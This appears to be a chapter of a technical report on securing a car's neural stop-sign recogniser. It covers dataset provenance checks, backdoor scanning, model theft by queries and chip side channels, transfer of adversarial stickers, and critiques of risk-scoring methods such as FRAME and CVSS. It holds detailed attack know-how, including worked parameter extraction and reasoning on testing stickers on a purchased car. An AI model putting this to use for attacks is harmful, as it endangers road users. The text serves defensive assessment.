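A provenance check establishes where each file came from and whether it has changed since. The supplier can compute a hash of each photograph, a short code that changes if the file does, and store it with the date, the source and the labeler's name. The assessor then recomputes the hashes from the files used in training and compares them with the stored ones. This is especially important when a public dataset is only a list of web addresses, because someone who takes over an old address can replace a picture after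 it has been inspected. Hashes can't show whether a photograph was already poisoned when it arrived. The system's component inventory should list the sources, so that the carmaker can find the affected models if one source turns out to be bad.

Checking labels by hand works better if the assessor concentrates on the least trusted sources and on the labels that an attacker would want to give to an object. Suppose that 250 of a million photographs show stop signs falsely labelled as speed limits. A random sample of 1,000 photographs has only a 22% chance of including one of them, and the assessor would need about 12,000 for a 95% chance. If only 20,000 photographs carry the label "speed limit", a random sample of about 240 of those gives the same 95% chance. Reviewers should also look for odd objects that keep appearing in one class, because the labels in a clean-label attack are correct.

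The next step is to scan the model, preferably with trigger reconstruction and at least one other method. The TrojAI test teams found that combining detectors from different research groups worked better than combining several from the same group. The assessor should scan the file that the carmaker will install, since someone could have swapped the model after training. If the scan produces a suspicious patch, the assessor should test it on a real sign, then search the training photographs for anything similar.

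For a component that brakes a car, the supplier should also train a second network from scratch on photographs it can trace to its own test cars, using random numbers chosen by the carmaker. Starting from the delivered model would take less training, but the Swedish-sign experiment showed that a backdoor can survive retraining. The second network will probably be less accurate because it has fewer photographs, but engineers can still run both networks on recordings from the road and inspect the signs that only the second one recognises. Most will have innocent explanations, such as an angle that one network handles badly, but a group of missed signs that all carry a yellow square would be much harder to explain innocently. The comparison cannot replace the scan, because it can reveal a trigger only if the trigger appears in the recordings. An insider who poisoned the test-car photographs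 could also have affected both networks.

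## Whether model theft is a safety problem

An attacker who can't access the supplier's photographs can still try to copy the finished recogniser. Copying it doesn't change how the car brakes, so it injures nobody, and much of the literature treats this kind of theft, called model extraction, as a commercial loss. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes trained models as intellectual property whose theft deprives the owner of a competitive advantage. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle cameras, classifies extraction as a direct threat to confidentiality but not to integrity or availability. On this view, an assessor concerned with injuries can largely treat theft as a legal matter for the company.

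The opposing view is that a copy of the model lets the attacker prepare other attacks in private. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, listed evasion, avoiding query fees and learning about the training data among the motives for theft. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) warns that a replicated model can make adversarial images more successful, as well as costing the company money. To decide between these views, an assessor needs to know how closely an attacker can copy the model and whether the copy makes the car easier to fool.

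### Solving for a simple model

Some models are so simple that an attacker can calculate their parameters from a few answers. A logistic model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the sum into a confidence score p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β))

Rearranging the formula gives:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β

The attacker chooses the inputs and sees p, so each query gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns. d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them.

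Suppose a toy model scores a sign from its redness and roundness. It returns 0.269 for the input (0, 0), 0.622 for (1, 0) and 0.500 for (0, 1). The left-hand side of the equation is then −1, 0.5 and 0, so the bias is −1, the weight for redness is 1.5 and the weight for roundness is 1.

Tramèr and colleagues tested model theft on Amazon's prediction service, using models they had trained in their own accounts. They needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a model that classifies handwritten digits, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. Without confidence scores, their attacks on several kinds of model still reached more than 99% agreement but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

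### Training a copy of a deep network

Nobody can solve for a deep network this easily. Attackers usually collect many images, record the target's answer to each, and train a new network on the results. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) tested an attack of this kind called Knockoff nets. They queried a traffic-sign classifier with 100,000 general photographs from ImageNet, which has no classes in common with the sign dataset. The target classified 98.1% of test signs correctly, and the copy 94.8%.

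In a separate comparison, they measured how much the copies suffered when the target returned only its top label.

| Target's task | Classes | Target's accuracy | Copy made with full scores | Copy made with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
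| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

Hiding the scores protected the bird model well but hardly protected the traffic-sign model. The stop-sign recogniser may therefore be easy to copy too, even though its owner hears only a warning sound. An automated screen could show the camera 100,000 pictures, for ten seconds each, in less than twelve days. The copy would probably be worse than the one in the table, because the sound only distinguishes "stop sign" from everything else and the camera blurs each picture.

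Atli and colleagues also found that theft can produce a poor copy. When the target was a small traffic-sign network trained from scratch, with an accuracy of 91.5%, the copy reached only 54.5%. *SecurityNet* (2023), which attacked a wide range of public models, found that theft tended to fail on the high-performing ones and that using a larger model for the copy didn't help.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained 180 copies of each of three image classifiers, using only labels and at most 45,000 queries per copy. Copies of more accurate targets were more faithful. They attribute this to copies reproducing a target's correct answers much better than its mistakes, which are few in a good model. They also found that a copy trained from scratch does better against a target trained from scratch than against a pretrained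 one. The poor copy in the 2019 study started from a pretrained network, so a mismatch in training may account for part of its failure. Three targets are too few to settle the matter, but a supplier shouldn't rely on its model's quality or unusual design to prevent copying.

Despite these results, Atli and colleagues concluded that an attacker who knows the task and has plenty of suitable unlabelled images can copy a complex model without detection. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also reports that images from the target model's field allow very faithful copies. Anyone with a dashboard camera can collect such images for a sign recogniser.

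Adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool, may also make it easier to copy. According to *Careful What You Wish For* (2022), attackers who can make only a few queries may get better copies of adversarially trained models than of ordinary ones.

### Matching accuracy and matching behaviour

A copy's *accuracy* is the share of test images it labels correctly. Its *fidelity* is the share on which it gives the same label as the target, right or wrong. If the target mislabels 2 of 100 signs and the copy mislabels 5, the copy's fidelity is 97% when it repeats both of the target's mistakes and 93% when the two networks mislabel different signs.

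A competitor who wants to sell a cheap sign recogniser needs an accurate copy, but an attacker designing a sticker needs one that changes its answer where the target does. Average fidelity on ordinary photographs is only a rough guide to whether a copy does this. *Army of Thieves* (2023) describes copies with high accuracy and high agreement that still failed to reproduce the target's decision boundaries, the dividing lines between one answer and another. A report that a thief "recovered 97% of the model's performance" is therefore of little use for judging safety.

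Exact recovery would remove the difficulty. Here the attacker looks for an equivalent network, which *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) defines as one that gives the same output as the target for every possible input. The equivalent network's parameters may be arranged differently, since swapping two neurons together with their connections does not change the output.

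The two-neuron recogniser from the discussion of certificates shows how this can work. Its score for a brightness of x is:

score = 0.5 − max(0, x − 0.4) − max(0, 0.6 − x)

An attacker who can set x freely and read the score precisely would see the score rise until x reaches 0.4, stay level until 0.6, and then fall. At each bend a neuron switches on or off, and the change in slope gives the size of its weight. The bend does not show on which side the neuron is active, because replacing max(0, x − 0.4) with max(0, 0.4 − x) would change the slope by the same amount. Attacks on real networks likewise recover the absolute values of a layer's weights first and then work out the signs, according to *Navigating the Deep* (2025).

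Cryptographers are extending these attacks quickly. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) covers targets that return only labels, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers image networks whose structure the attacker doesn't know. The main obstacle to using these attacks on a car is that the attacker has to control the network's inputs very precisely, and a picture held in front of the car passes through a lens, a sensor and a rescaling step before it reaches the network. Recovering the network exactly by showing pictures to the camera therefore looks impractical for now. It is more plausible for an attacker who can feed numbers straight into the car's computer.

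### Taking the model from the device

A car owner can take the car's computer apart. A chip's electromagnetic emissions depend slightly on the numbers it is processing, so they can leak information about the model. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, measured these emissions on Google's Edge TPU, a low-power chip for running neural networks in small devices. They recovered the type and settings of each layer in 18 published vision models, three of them object detectors, with an average accuracy of 99.91%.

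The researchers recovered the model's layers but none of its weights. They had the chip on a bench with its cooling removed, and could run their own models on it for comparison. Each layer took about three hours, so a detector with 104 layers would take about 13 days. Knowing the layers is not enough to fool a camera, but an attacker who knows them knows what kind of surrogate to build.

Other groups have recovered weights. In the BarraCUDA attack, described in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), researchers extracted weights and biases from a network on a Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer. They had physical access, already knew the network's structure, chose its inputs, and recorded about 15 million measurements over ten days. Horvath and colleagues extended this work to the specialised circuits that most large networks now use, but their target, on a newer Jetson, had only two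 layers. They also detected emissions from a desktop graphics card from a metre away, through glass, though they describe this part as exploratory.

Horvath and colleagues point out that a thief may need only some of the weights. If a company adapts a public model by changing a small part of it, the thief can download the rest. This could apply to the recogniser, since its supplier may have started from a downloaded network.

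The Jetson and Edge TPU experiments used development boards. The best evidence from a production car concerns Tesla's driver-assistance computer. Its Hardware 4 version, from 2023, downloads encrypted weights and decrypts them only in protected memory. In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues bypassed the computer's start-up checks on a bench, with some components removed. The chip's root keys seem to be safe, but the paper lists the weight encryption key among the secrets an attacker can extract. A thief could presumably use it to decrypt the model.

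Older Tesla computers are also exposed. A December 2025 Chaos Computer Club talk, *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, presented an unpatchable flaw in all Tegra X2 chips and an exploit for it that also works on Autopilot 2 and 2.5 hardware. A thief who controls the computer is much closer to copying the model, but still has to find and interpret the weights.

Evidence from medical hardware is more limited. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, uses emissions from the Edge TPU to recover the data going into a network, and mentions medical images as an example of what such devices process. Recovering such images would violate a patient's privacy but would not make a diagnosis less reliable.

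### Whether a copy helps to fool the car

An attack prepared on a surrogate may not transfer to the real target. According to *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, transfer depends on how similar the two models' decision boundaries are and how well the attack generalises beyond the surrogate. Published transfer rates for traffic signs vary widely.

In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), patches designed on one academic network fooled others up to 74% of the time, but patches from three of the four networks transferred poorly to the fourth, perhaps because it had a different design. *DARTS* (2018) reported success rates above 90% for its best-performing signs in drive-by tests with a second network, but one set of its attacks transferred only about 7% of the time in digital tests.

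Most of the patterns that Wang and colleagues developed on public surrogate models failed on commercial cars. But one attack that worked every time had a transfer rate below 20% in the paper that introduced it. Laboratory transfer rates can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate how often an attack will work on a commercial car.

A stolen copy might be more useful for preparing attacks than a public model of the same kind, but the evidence is indirect. In *Army of Thieves*, attacks prepared on stolen copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier transferred better than attacks from a publicly available generator, especially when the copy had the same architecture as the target. The generator used a different attack method and was trained on different images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of theft. Sun and colleagues found that their patches worked about as well on two variants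 of a driving model as on a model whose weights they knew. All the models used the same type of image-processing network, and one variant had been trained further. A stolen copy of a recogniser might therefore remain useful for attacking the next version.

The carmaker has the real model, so it can measure how much a stolen one would help an attacker. It could design three sets of stickers with the same attack method and time limit, using a public sign detector for the first, a copy of the model made through the camera for the second, and the supplier's own model file for the third, then test them all on the car. If the stickers worked on 10%, 15% and 60% of approaches respectively, copying the model through the camera would help an attacker very little, but a leaked file would be dangerous, and the carmaker should spend its money on protecting the file.

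An attacker may also succeed without a copy of the model. In Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), researchers had full control of the car's computer but still treated its neural networks as a black box, partly because Tesla had compiled some layers into a private format. They judged training a surrogate model too slow because each query took at least a second. Instead, they used the car's outputs to improve their attack images. They started the wipers on a dry windscreen by showing the camera a picture on a television. They also misled the car towards the oncoming lane by placing a few small stickers on the road.

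Neither of those physical attacks required breaking into the target car. Keeping a model secret gives limited protection when anyone can buy the product and experiment on it. According to the South China Morning Post, Tesla replied that the lane attack was "not a real-world concern" because the driver can take over at any time. That reply has the usual weakness of relying on an attentive driver.

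A low transfer rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can test stickers on a purchased car. If each sticker designed on a surrogate has an independent 10% chance of working, an attacker who tries 20 in a private car park has an 88% chance of finding at least one that works, and needs to take only that one to the junction. The chance is lower if some cars resist every sticker of a given type, as the commercial tests suggest.

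### Re-rating the sticker attack

If a stolen copy works as well as the confidential model file, the sticker attack no longer gets 7 points for knowledge, so its TARA score falls from 21 to 14. That raises its feasibility from low to medium and its risk value from 3 to 4.

Somebody has to steal the model first, though, and that work counts too. The table compares the original rating with three plausible cases.

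| Factor | Original rating | Model has leaked | Attacker extracts it from the chip | Someone has published a working pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 | 17 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **21** | **14** | **31** | **4** |
| **Feasibility** | Low | Medium | Very low | High |
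| **Risk value** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

An attack is rated as harder if the attacker must spend up to six months extracting the weights with specialised equipment than if the attacker already has the file. But the extraction has to be done only once. If the thief posts the model online, everyone else starts from 14 points, and if the thief posts a sticker that works, a vandal needs only a printer and a few minutes at the sign. A team that rates only the first thief would therefore badly underestimate the danger. Copying the model by showing pictures to the camera falls somewhere in between. Showing the pictures takes less than two weeks, so the whole attack might still fit into a month and score 14 if the copy is good enough.

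Breier and Hou's rule gives a simpler answer because it treats knowledge as public until the manufacturer proves otherwise. Given the results on Tesla's computers, the carmaker would struggle to prove that nobody could recover the model from a purchased car, so it should probably have used 14 from the start.

Even then, theft would not raise the recogniser's highest rating, because covering the sign with ordinary tape already scores only 4 points and needs no model. Preventing theft becomes more worthwhile once the carmaker has dealt with such easy attacks, for example by adding a map of stop signs. A stolen model would also be more useful for designing a pattern that drivers and road crews mistake for harmless graffiti.

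### Which defences reduce the danger

*Query limits* can slow copying when the model runs on a company's server, as in the insulin-dose system. The company can limit each account's queries, charge for large numbers of them and look for unusual patterns. Atli and colleagues note that an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, and that strict limits also inconvenience honest users. Query limits are unsuitable in a car because the recogniser has to examine every image from the camera.

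Filtering out suspicious queries has a similar problem. Atli and colleagues built a filter that flagged 99% of the unrelated photographs sent to their traffic-sign model, but also about 1% of genuine sign images. An online service might tolerate that error rate, but a car that ignores flagged images could miss a real sign. The filter also would not catch an attacker who used photographs of real signs.

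*Coarser outputs* make copying slower and less accurate, which reduces the danger somewhat. The traffic-sign results suggest that the benefit for the recogniser is small, but the carmaker should still ensure that the diagnostic port doesn't reveal exact confidence scores. Rounding the scores is a weaker measure than removing them. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) cites Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja's paper *Output rounding is not a free defense against cryptanalytic neural network extraction*.

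*Encrypted storage* addresses the most damaging case, a thief who gets the supplier's own file. But every car must be able to decrypt the model, and all the cars run the same one, so a thief who breaks into one car's computer gets the weights for the whole fleet, even if each computer has its own key. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommend keeping keys in dedicated hardware slots wherever possible, so that software never handles them. Encryption also doesn't stop a thief from copying the model through the camera.

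Protection against leaked signals has to be added separately. Kurian and colleagues suggest inserting dummy operations, changing the order of the layers at random, or running other tasks at the same time. These defences are untested, and any extra work on the chip could delay braking. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes a way to add side-channel protection to existing Edge TPUs.

Keeping the model secret also makes safety problems harder to find. According to Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat*, the hardware security that protects Tesla's models from competitors also keeps outsiders from data that could help them investigate crashes. Kühnapfel and colleagues add that access to the system lets independent researchers look for vulnerabilities, including adversarial ones. The carmaker can avoid some of these problems by giving its assessors the model under a confidentiality agreement.

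*Watermarking* helps to prove theft but does not make the car safer. In one method, DAWN, the owner's service occasionally returns a false answer, and a network trained on the service's answers learns the same errors. If the owner finds a suspicious product, it can submit the same images and check for those errors. Deliberate mistakes would be unacceptable in a recogniser that controls braking. The owner must also be able to query the suspected copy, so the method can catch a competitor who sells the copy but not someone who keeps it private and uses it only to design stickers.

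## Whether attack risks can be scored and ranked

Tests for stickers, poisoning and theft will probably leave the carmaker with more findings than it can fix before the next release. Many security managers would like a number for each finding, because they could then put very different problems in one list and use the numbers easily in a budget. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) uses random simulations, based on ranges for the likelihood and impact of attacks, to estimate how much a company might lose.

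Critics reply that the likelihood of an attack changes as attackers respond to defenses. Suppose an attacker is equally likely to choose any of three ways to hide a stop sign. If the carmaker blocks one of them, a calculation with fixed probabilities shows the risk falling by a third. But if the attacker switches to one of the other two, the risk hasn't fallen. People who take this objection seriously tend to prefer decision rules, such as "before the next release, fix anything that could kill someone and affects every car". The carmaker can apply that rule using facts about its cars, without predicting what attackers will do.

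### How FRAME calculates a score

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a largely automated way to score attacks on many kinds of system. The system's owner answers 33 questions with one attacker in mind, such as a customer or an employee. Eleven questions cover how bad various outcomes would be, 18 cover conditions that make attacks easier or harder, and four cover the model. A language model rewords the questions to suit the system, so the owner doesn't need to know the research on attacks.

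FRAME turns the answers about outcomes and conditions into numbers between 0 and 1. The feasibility of an attack is the product of the scores for everything it depends on:

F = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ

Suppose a sticker attack has four scores: 0.9 for how easily the attacker can collect similar photographs, 0.4 for how much they know about the model, 0.8 for how little the car checks its inputs, and 0.9 for how easily the attacker can reach the sign. The product is about 0.26. FRAME calculates separate values for digital and physical versions of an attack, which differ only in how the attacker delivers the input.

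Products of many fractions are often tiny, so FRAME takes logarithms and rescales the results. The easiest attack on the list gets 1 and the hardest gets 0:

N = (log(F + ε) − min) / (max − min)

Here ε is a very small number used to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and min and max are the lowest and highest logarithms on the list. If the feasibility values on the list range from 0.0005 to 0.5, the sticker attack gets about 0.9.

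FRAME then multiplies N by a success rate from published research. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract attack results from papers in leading conferences and journals. They checked 50 random records by hand and gave them an average accuracy of 0.8. If the collection contains attacks that match the system exactly, FRAME uses only those. Otherwise it gradually loosens the criteria and gives less weight to poorer matches. For example, if attacks on sign detectors succeed 60% of the time and attacks on all image models succeed 80% of the time, weights of 3 and 1 give a success rate of 65%.

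The product of N and the success rate is the likelihood L for one version of the attack. FRAME combines the two versions as if they were independent, then multiplies by the impact I to get a score out of 10:

L = 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical)

S = 10 × L × I

The sticker attack has a success rate of 60%, an impact of 0.9 and no digital version, so it scores 10 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 4.9.

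A few rules override the calculated score. A white-box attack scores zero unless the attacker has complete knowledge of the model or full access to its workings, and an attack that needs confidence scores is ruled out if the attacker can't see them. These rules are sensible for an attacker whose abilities are fixed, but a carmaker that assumes its model file is secret would score every white-box attack zero, and a single leak would make those scores wrong.

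### Errors and side effects in the formulas

The published formula for impact multiplies together one minus the severity of each outcome:

I = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with the number and severity of outcomes, but this formula makes it fall. An attack with one outcome of severity 0.9 would have an impact of 0.1, and the worst possible outcome would make the risk zero. Their results also conflict with the formula. The top attack on an email filter scored 7.48, which requires an impact of at least 0.748. Under the published formula, no outcome of that attack could then have a severity above about 0.25, yet the filter's owners stressed how severe the attack was. Shapira and colleagues probably meant one minus this product, which is how CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, combines its impacts. Anyone implementing FRAME from the paper would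 need to make that correction.

The rescaling is a deeper problem, because it makes each attack's score depend on the other attacks on the list. The table shows invented values for physical attacks on the recogniser, each with the maximum impact of 1.

| Attack | Feasibility | Success rate | Score | Score after adding a harder attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers improved by trial and error | 0.5 | 30% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
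| Stickers designed on a surrogate model | 0.05 | 50% | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Stickers designed on the supplier's model file | 0.005 | 90% | 0 | 4.5 |
| Stickers designed on a model extracted from the chip | 0.00005 | 90% | Not listed | 0 |

Adding one very difficult attack moves the model-file attack from the bottom of the list to the top, although neither the car nor the model-file attack has changed. The scores can also hide an improvement. If the carmaker made every attack ten times harder, all the logarithms would fall by the same amount and the scores would stay the same, apart from the tiny effect of ε.

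For the same reason, scores from different systems are not comparable. The easiest attack on any system gets a feasibility of 1, however well protected the system is. Shigol, Peled and colleagues nevertheless compare FRAME scores for five satellite applications in *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*. Their average scores for integrity attacks range from 6.97 for an anti-jamming system to 9.03 for one that steers radio beams. They also call anti-jamming and telemetry fault detection especially vulnerable, though these two have the lowest averages of the five.

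Shigol and colleagues add weights for a satellite's circumstances. For example, a model in users' equipment gets 1.0 and one in the satellite's core systems gets 0.1, while private operators get 0.8 and governments get 0.2. They acknowledge that the weights are rules of thumb. When they varied the weights, the scores shifted but integrity attacks still ranked highest, which is only weak support for the weights. If a weight multiplies the feasibility of every attack on a system equally, FRAME's rescaling cancels it, so the shifts suggest that the weights enter the calculation in some other way.

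An attack's feasibility score also depends on the number of factors. If every factor scores 0.7, an attack that depends on three of them has a feasibility of 0.34, and one that depends on eight, as some of the poisoning attacks on FRAME's list do, has 0.06. An expert who split one factor into two would therefore make an attack look less feasible.

### Updating a score after a defence

Shapira and colleagues also show how to update a score after adversarial training, by multiplying it by the attack's success rate against the retrained model. In their example, a score of 6.0 drops to 1.8 because the attack now succeeds 30% of the time.

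The published rule multiplies the old score by the new success rate, but the old score already includes the old success rate. If a defence cuts the success rate from 60% to 30%, a score of 6.0 should fall to 6.0 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 3.0. Under the published rule, even a defence that left the rate at 60% would appear to work, because the score would fall to 6.0 × 0.6 = 3.6.

This could change what the owner fixes next. Shapira and colleagues apply the rule to a model that ranks product reviews on a shopping site. The scores of the top two attacks fall from 5.984 and 5.593 to 1.795 and 1.678, which puts an attack that slows the system down in first place at 2.849. For a text system with no physical attacks, a score of 5.984 implies an old success rate of at least 59.8%. The original top attack's corrected score could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.0, so it might still be the largest risk.

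### The test on six systems

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems in use at different organisations. These were the review ranker, the email filter, and models for steering mobile-phone traffic, ranking product images, directing satellite beams and judging whether products are relevant. People who worked closely with each system filled in the questionnaire. They then saw the attacks FRAME ranked highest and said whether they agreed these were the main risks. Three specialists in attacks on machine learning also reviewed the output, discussed each case and filled in one questionnaire together.

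The owners agreed with the ranking in every case. On average, the specialists rated FRAME's overall accuracy 9 out of 10, and individual attacks 9.2 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance. They asked for another question about how many queries an attacker needs, because a monitoring system may detect thousands of them.

These marks show that people find the rankings plausible, which is useful for a method aimed at non-specialists, but they don't show that the rankings are right. Everyone had seen FRAME's answer before judging it, and people accept a reasonable list more easily than they notice what it leaves out. The owners had also supplied the answers behind the scores, and the three specialists gave a joint verdict, which counts as one opinion. In a stronger test, the specialists would rank the attacks separately before seeing any scores. It would be better still for a red team to carry out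 some high-ranked and some low-ranked attacks.

Published success rates are especially unreliable for the carmaker, because researchers seldom publish attacks that fail and usually test against other laboratories' models. When Wang and colleagues tried sign attacks on commercial cars, the attacks succeeded about an eighth as often as in the original papers, so a score based on the published rates would be far too high.

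Kathrin Grosse and Alexandre Alahi reviewed more than 170 papers for *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (2024), and rated attacks in words, by exposure and severity, instead of calculating a score. They concluded that the field needs more realistic evaluations and more research on attacks during training, transfer between models and effects on the whole vehicle. Whether an attack is practical often depends on these factors, so the carmaker can use published success rates to decide what to test, but should replace them with its own results before ranking attacks.

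### Following an attacker through the network

FRAME scores each attack by itself, but an intruder may need several steps to reach a model. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) extends MulVAL, an open-source tool that draws *attack graphs*, to cover learned components. These graphs show which conditions an attacker must meet to take each step and what the step makes possible. For example, an attacker can poison a model if its owner regularly retrains it and the attacker can write to its training data.

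The risk of a result is its impact multiplied by the likelihood that an attacker achieves it. If a step needs several conditions, the tool multiplies their likelihoods. If any of several routes is enough, it calculates the chance that at least one works. For two routes with likelihoods of 0.71 and 0.35, that chance is 1 − 0.29 × 0.65, or about 0.81.

Bitton and colleagues compare two ways to fool a model in an invented company network, multiplying likelihood by impact to get the risk of each. In the first, the attacker queries the prediction service directly and searches for an input that fools the model. This has a likelihood of about 0.6 and an impact of 0.33, so the risk is 0.2. In the second, the attacker takes over a web server (likelihood 0.71), uses it to break into the database of training data (0.61) and poisons the model (0.35). The impact is 0.66, because this attack counts as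 both tampering and denial of service. The risk is 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.1, so the company should deal with the direct attack first.

That advice depends on which part of the paper the company follows. The worked example gives the poisoning attack 0.35 because it performs poorly, but the published equation gives 0.35 to attacks that perform well and 0.71 to those that perform poorly. Under the equation, the poisoning route has a risk of 0.203 and the direct attack 0.201, which reverses their ranking. The worked example makes more sense, since an attack that performs better should be more likely to succeed.

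Even then, the likelihoods of 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 come from an older version of CVSS, where they stand for high, medium and low complexity, and are not measured frequencies. The impact values count the kinds of harm but leave out injuries. The graph is more useful than the arithmetic because it shows that repairing the web server would close the whole poisoning route, whatever the probabilities are. A graph of the carmaker's update system could also show whether one stolen password gives access to both the model and the map of stop signs.

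### Weights from experts

Bitton and colleagues also wanted a general severity score for each type of attack. They asked eight specialists to compare attack attributes in pairs, such as whether it is harder for an attacker to get similar data or to manipulate a sensor's input. They used the analytic hierarchy process, a standard procedure, to turn these comparisons into weights. The specialists had to revise answers that were too inconsistent with one another. Their agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, where above 0.6 counts as strong.

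The severity scores depended most on what the attacker needs to have and know, and less on the attack's impact and success rate. The highest scores therefore went to evasion and model extraction by attackers who see only a model's decisions. Poisoning scored relatively low despite its impact, because the attacker must be able to write to the training data.

That reasoning fails for the recogniser because anyone can upload photographs to the public dataset. In FRAME's assessment of mobile-phone traffic steering, where attackers' own devices supply training data, a backdoor ranked first with a score of 7.0. In the satellite study, a form of model poisoning ranked in the top five for four of the five applications. General severity scores are therefore a poor substitute for checking who can change the data. A view shared by eight specialists may still be wrong for a particular car.

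*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) scores an organisation's protections rather than predicting attacks. This is a real advantage, because an organisation can check its own protections more easily than an attacker's intentions. The framework leaves out pairwise comparisons because they would require too many answers from the assessor. But weighted averages can mislead. With equal weights, a supplier with perfect access control, perfect logging and no checks on its photographs would average 0.67, yet an attacker would simply target the photographs. Such a score should always come with a list of the weakest protections.

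### Weighting errors by damage and frequency

Carmakers already have a way to combine many test results into one number. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, apply the definition of risk from decision theory. They work at Volkswagen and the testing company Neurocat. For each input x and disturbance δ, a loss function L states how much damage the model's output f(x + δ) would do. The risk is the average damage over the inputs and disturbances the model will meet:

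ρ = average of L(f(x + δ))

An assessor can count a missed pedestrian on the road more heavily than one on the pavement. Schwerdtner and colleagues store the damage for every combination of loss function, image and disturbance in a large table, the *risk tensor*. If a carmaker starts selling in a rainier country, it can change the weight for rain without running the model again. The table also shows which conditions contribute most to the total risk.

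They tested the method on 20 image classifiers using rain, fog, random noise, changes in brightness and three kinds of attack. They measured damage as the probability that the model's answer changes, so the study offers little help in estimating real harm.

One of their examples assumes a 0.1% chance that somebody has attacked a street sign. That figure can determine the result. Suppose the recogniser misses 0.1% of signs in clear weather, 1% in rain and 60% of attacked signs, and that it rains 10% of the time.

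| Assumed share of signs attacked | Overall miss rate | Share of misses due to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.20% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 24% |
| 1% | 0.79% | 76% |

A carmaker can measure how often it rains but has no comparable data on how often attacks occur. Depending on the frequency it assumes, attacks are either a minor nuisance or the main problem.

Reliability estimates have the same limitation. An engineer divides the possible inputs into small groups, estimates how often the model fails in each, and weights the results by an *operational profile*, a description of how often each group occurs in use. Suppose the recogniser misses 90% of signs with a certain pattern of leaves in front, and that one sign in a million has such a pattern. This adds less than one miss per million signs, so the engineer can reasonably ignore it. But an attacker who copies the pattern can make the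 recogniser miss 90% of the signs they choose. The estimate cannot be used to judge that risk, because it weights the pattern by how often leaves happen to form it. It is still useful, because the carmaker can use it to work out how many more signs the recogniser would miss in everyday use if a defence were added.

### Scoring a model weakness with CVSS

Security teams already use CVSS to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score for a flaw that affects only one system is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal. One part is the exploitability formula that TARA borrows to rate feasibility. The other is the impact:

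Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A))

Here C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A high loss of integrity alone gives an impact of 3.6.

Some of the fields are easy to fill in for a sticker on a stop sign, since the vandal needs no privileges and a wrong detection is clearly a loss of integrity. The attack vector is harder to choose, as it was in TARA. If the team chooses "physical" and rates the attack as easy as possible in every other field, the score is 4.6. Choosing "adjacent" instead gives 6.5, and "network" gives 7.5. It is also unclear whether driving past the sign counts as an action by the user.

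Like TARA, CVSS has no field for an attack's success rate or the number of cars at risk. It also has none for the months it may take to retrain a model. Version 4.0 fits somewhat better because it separates the vulnerable system from the systems that depend on it, in this case the recogniser and the brakes. An organisation can also mark the consequences for the dependent system as safety-related, which can raise the score. But the score still describes the severity of a flaw, not the probability of an accident.

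The research organisation MITRE wrote a rubric for applying version 3 of CVSS to medical devices, which the US Food and Drug Administration qualified as a development tool in 2020. Its structured questions cover, for instance, whether a flaw could affect diagnosis, monitoring or the delivery of treatment. For the insulin-dose system, an analyst using the rubric would rate a falsified glucose reading as a high loss of integrity. The rubric should make different analysts' scores more alike, but it does not change the CVSS formula, so the manufacturer still has to assess harm to patients separately.

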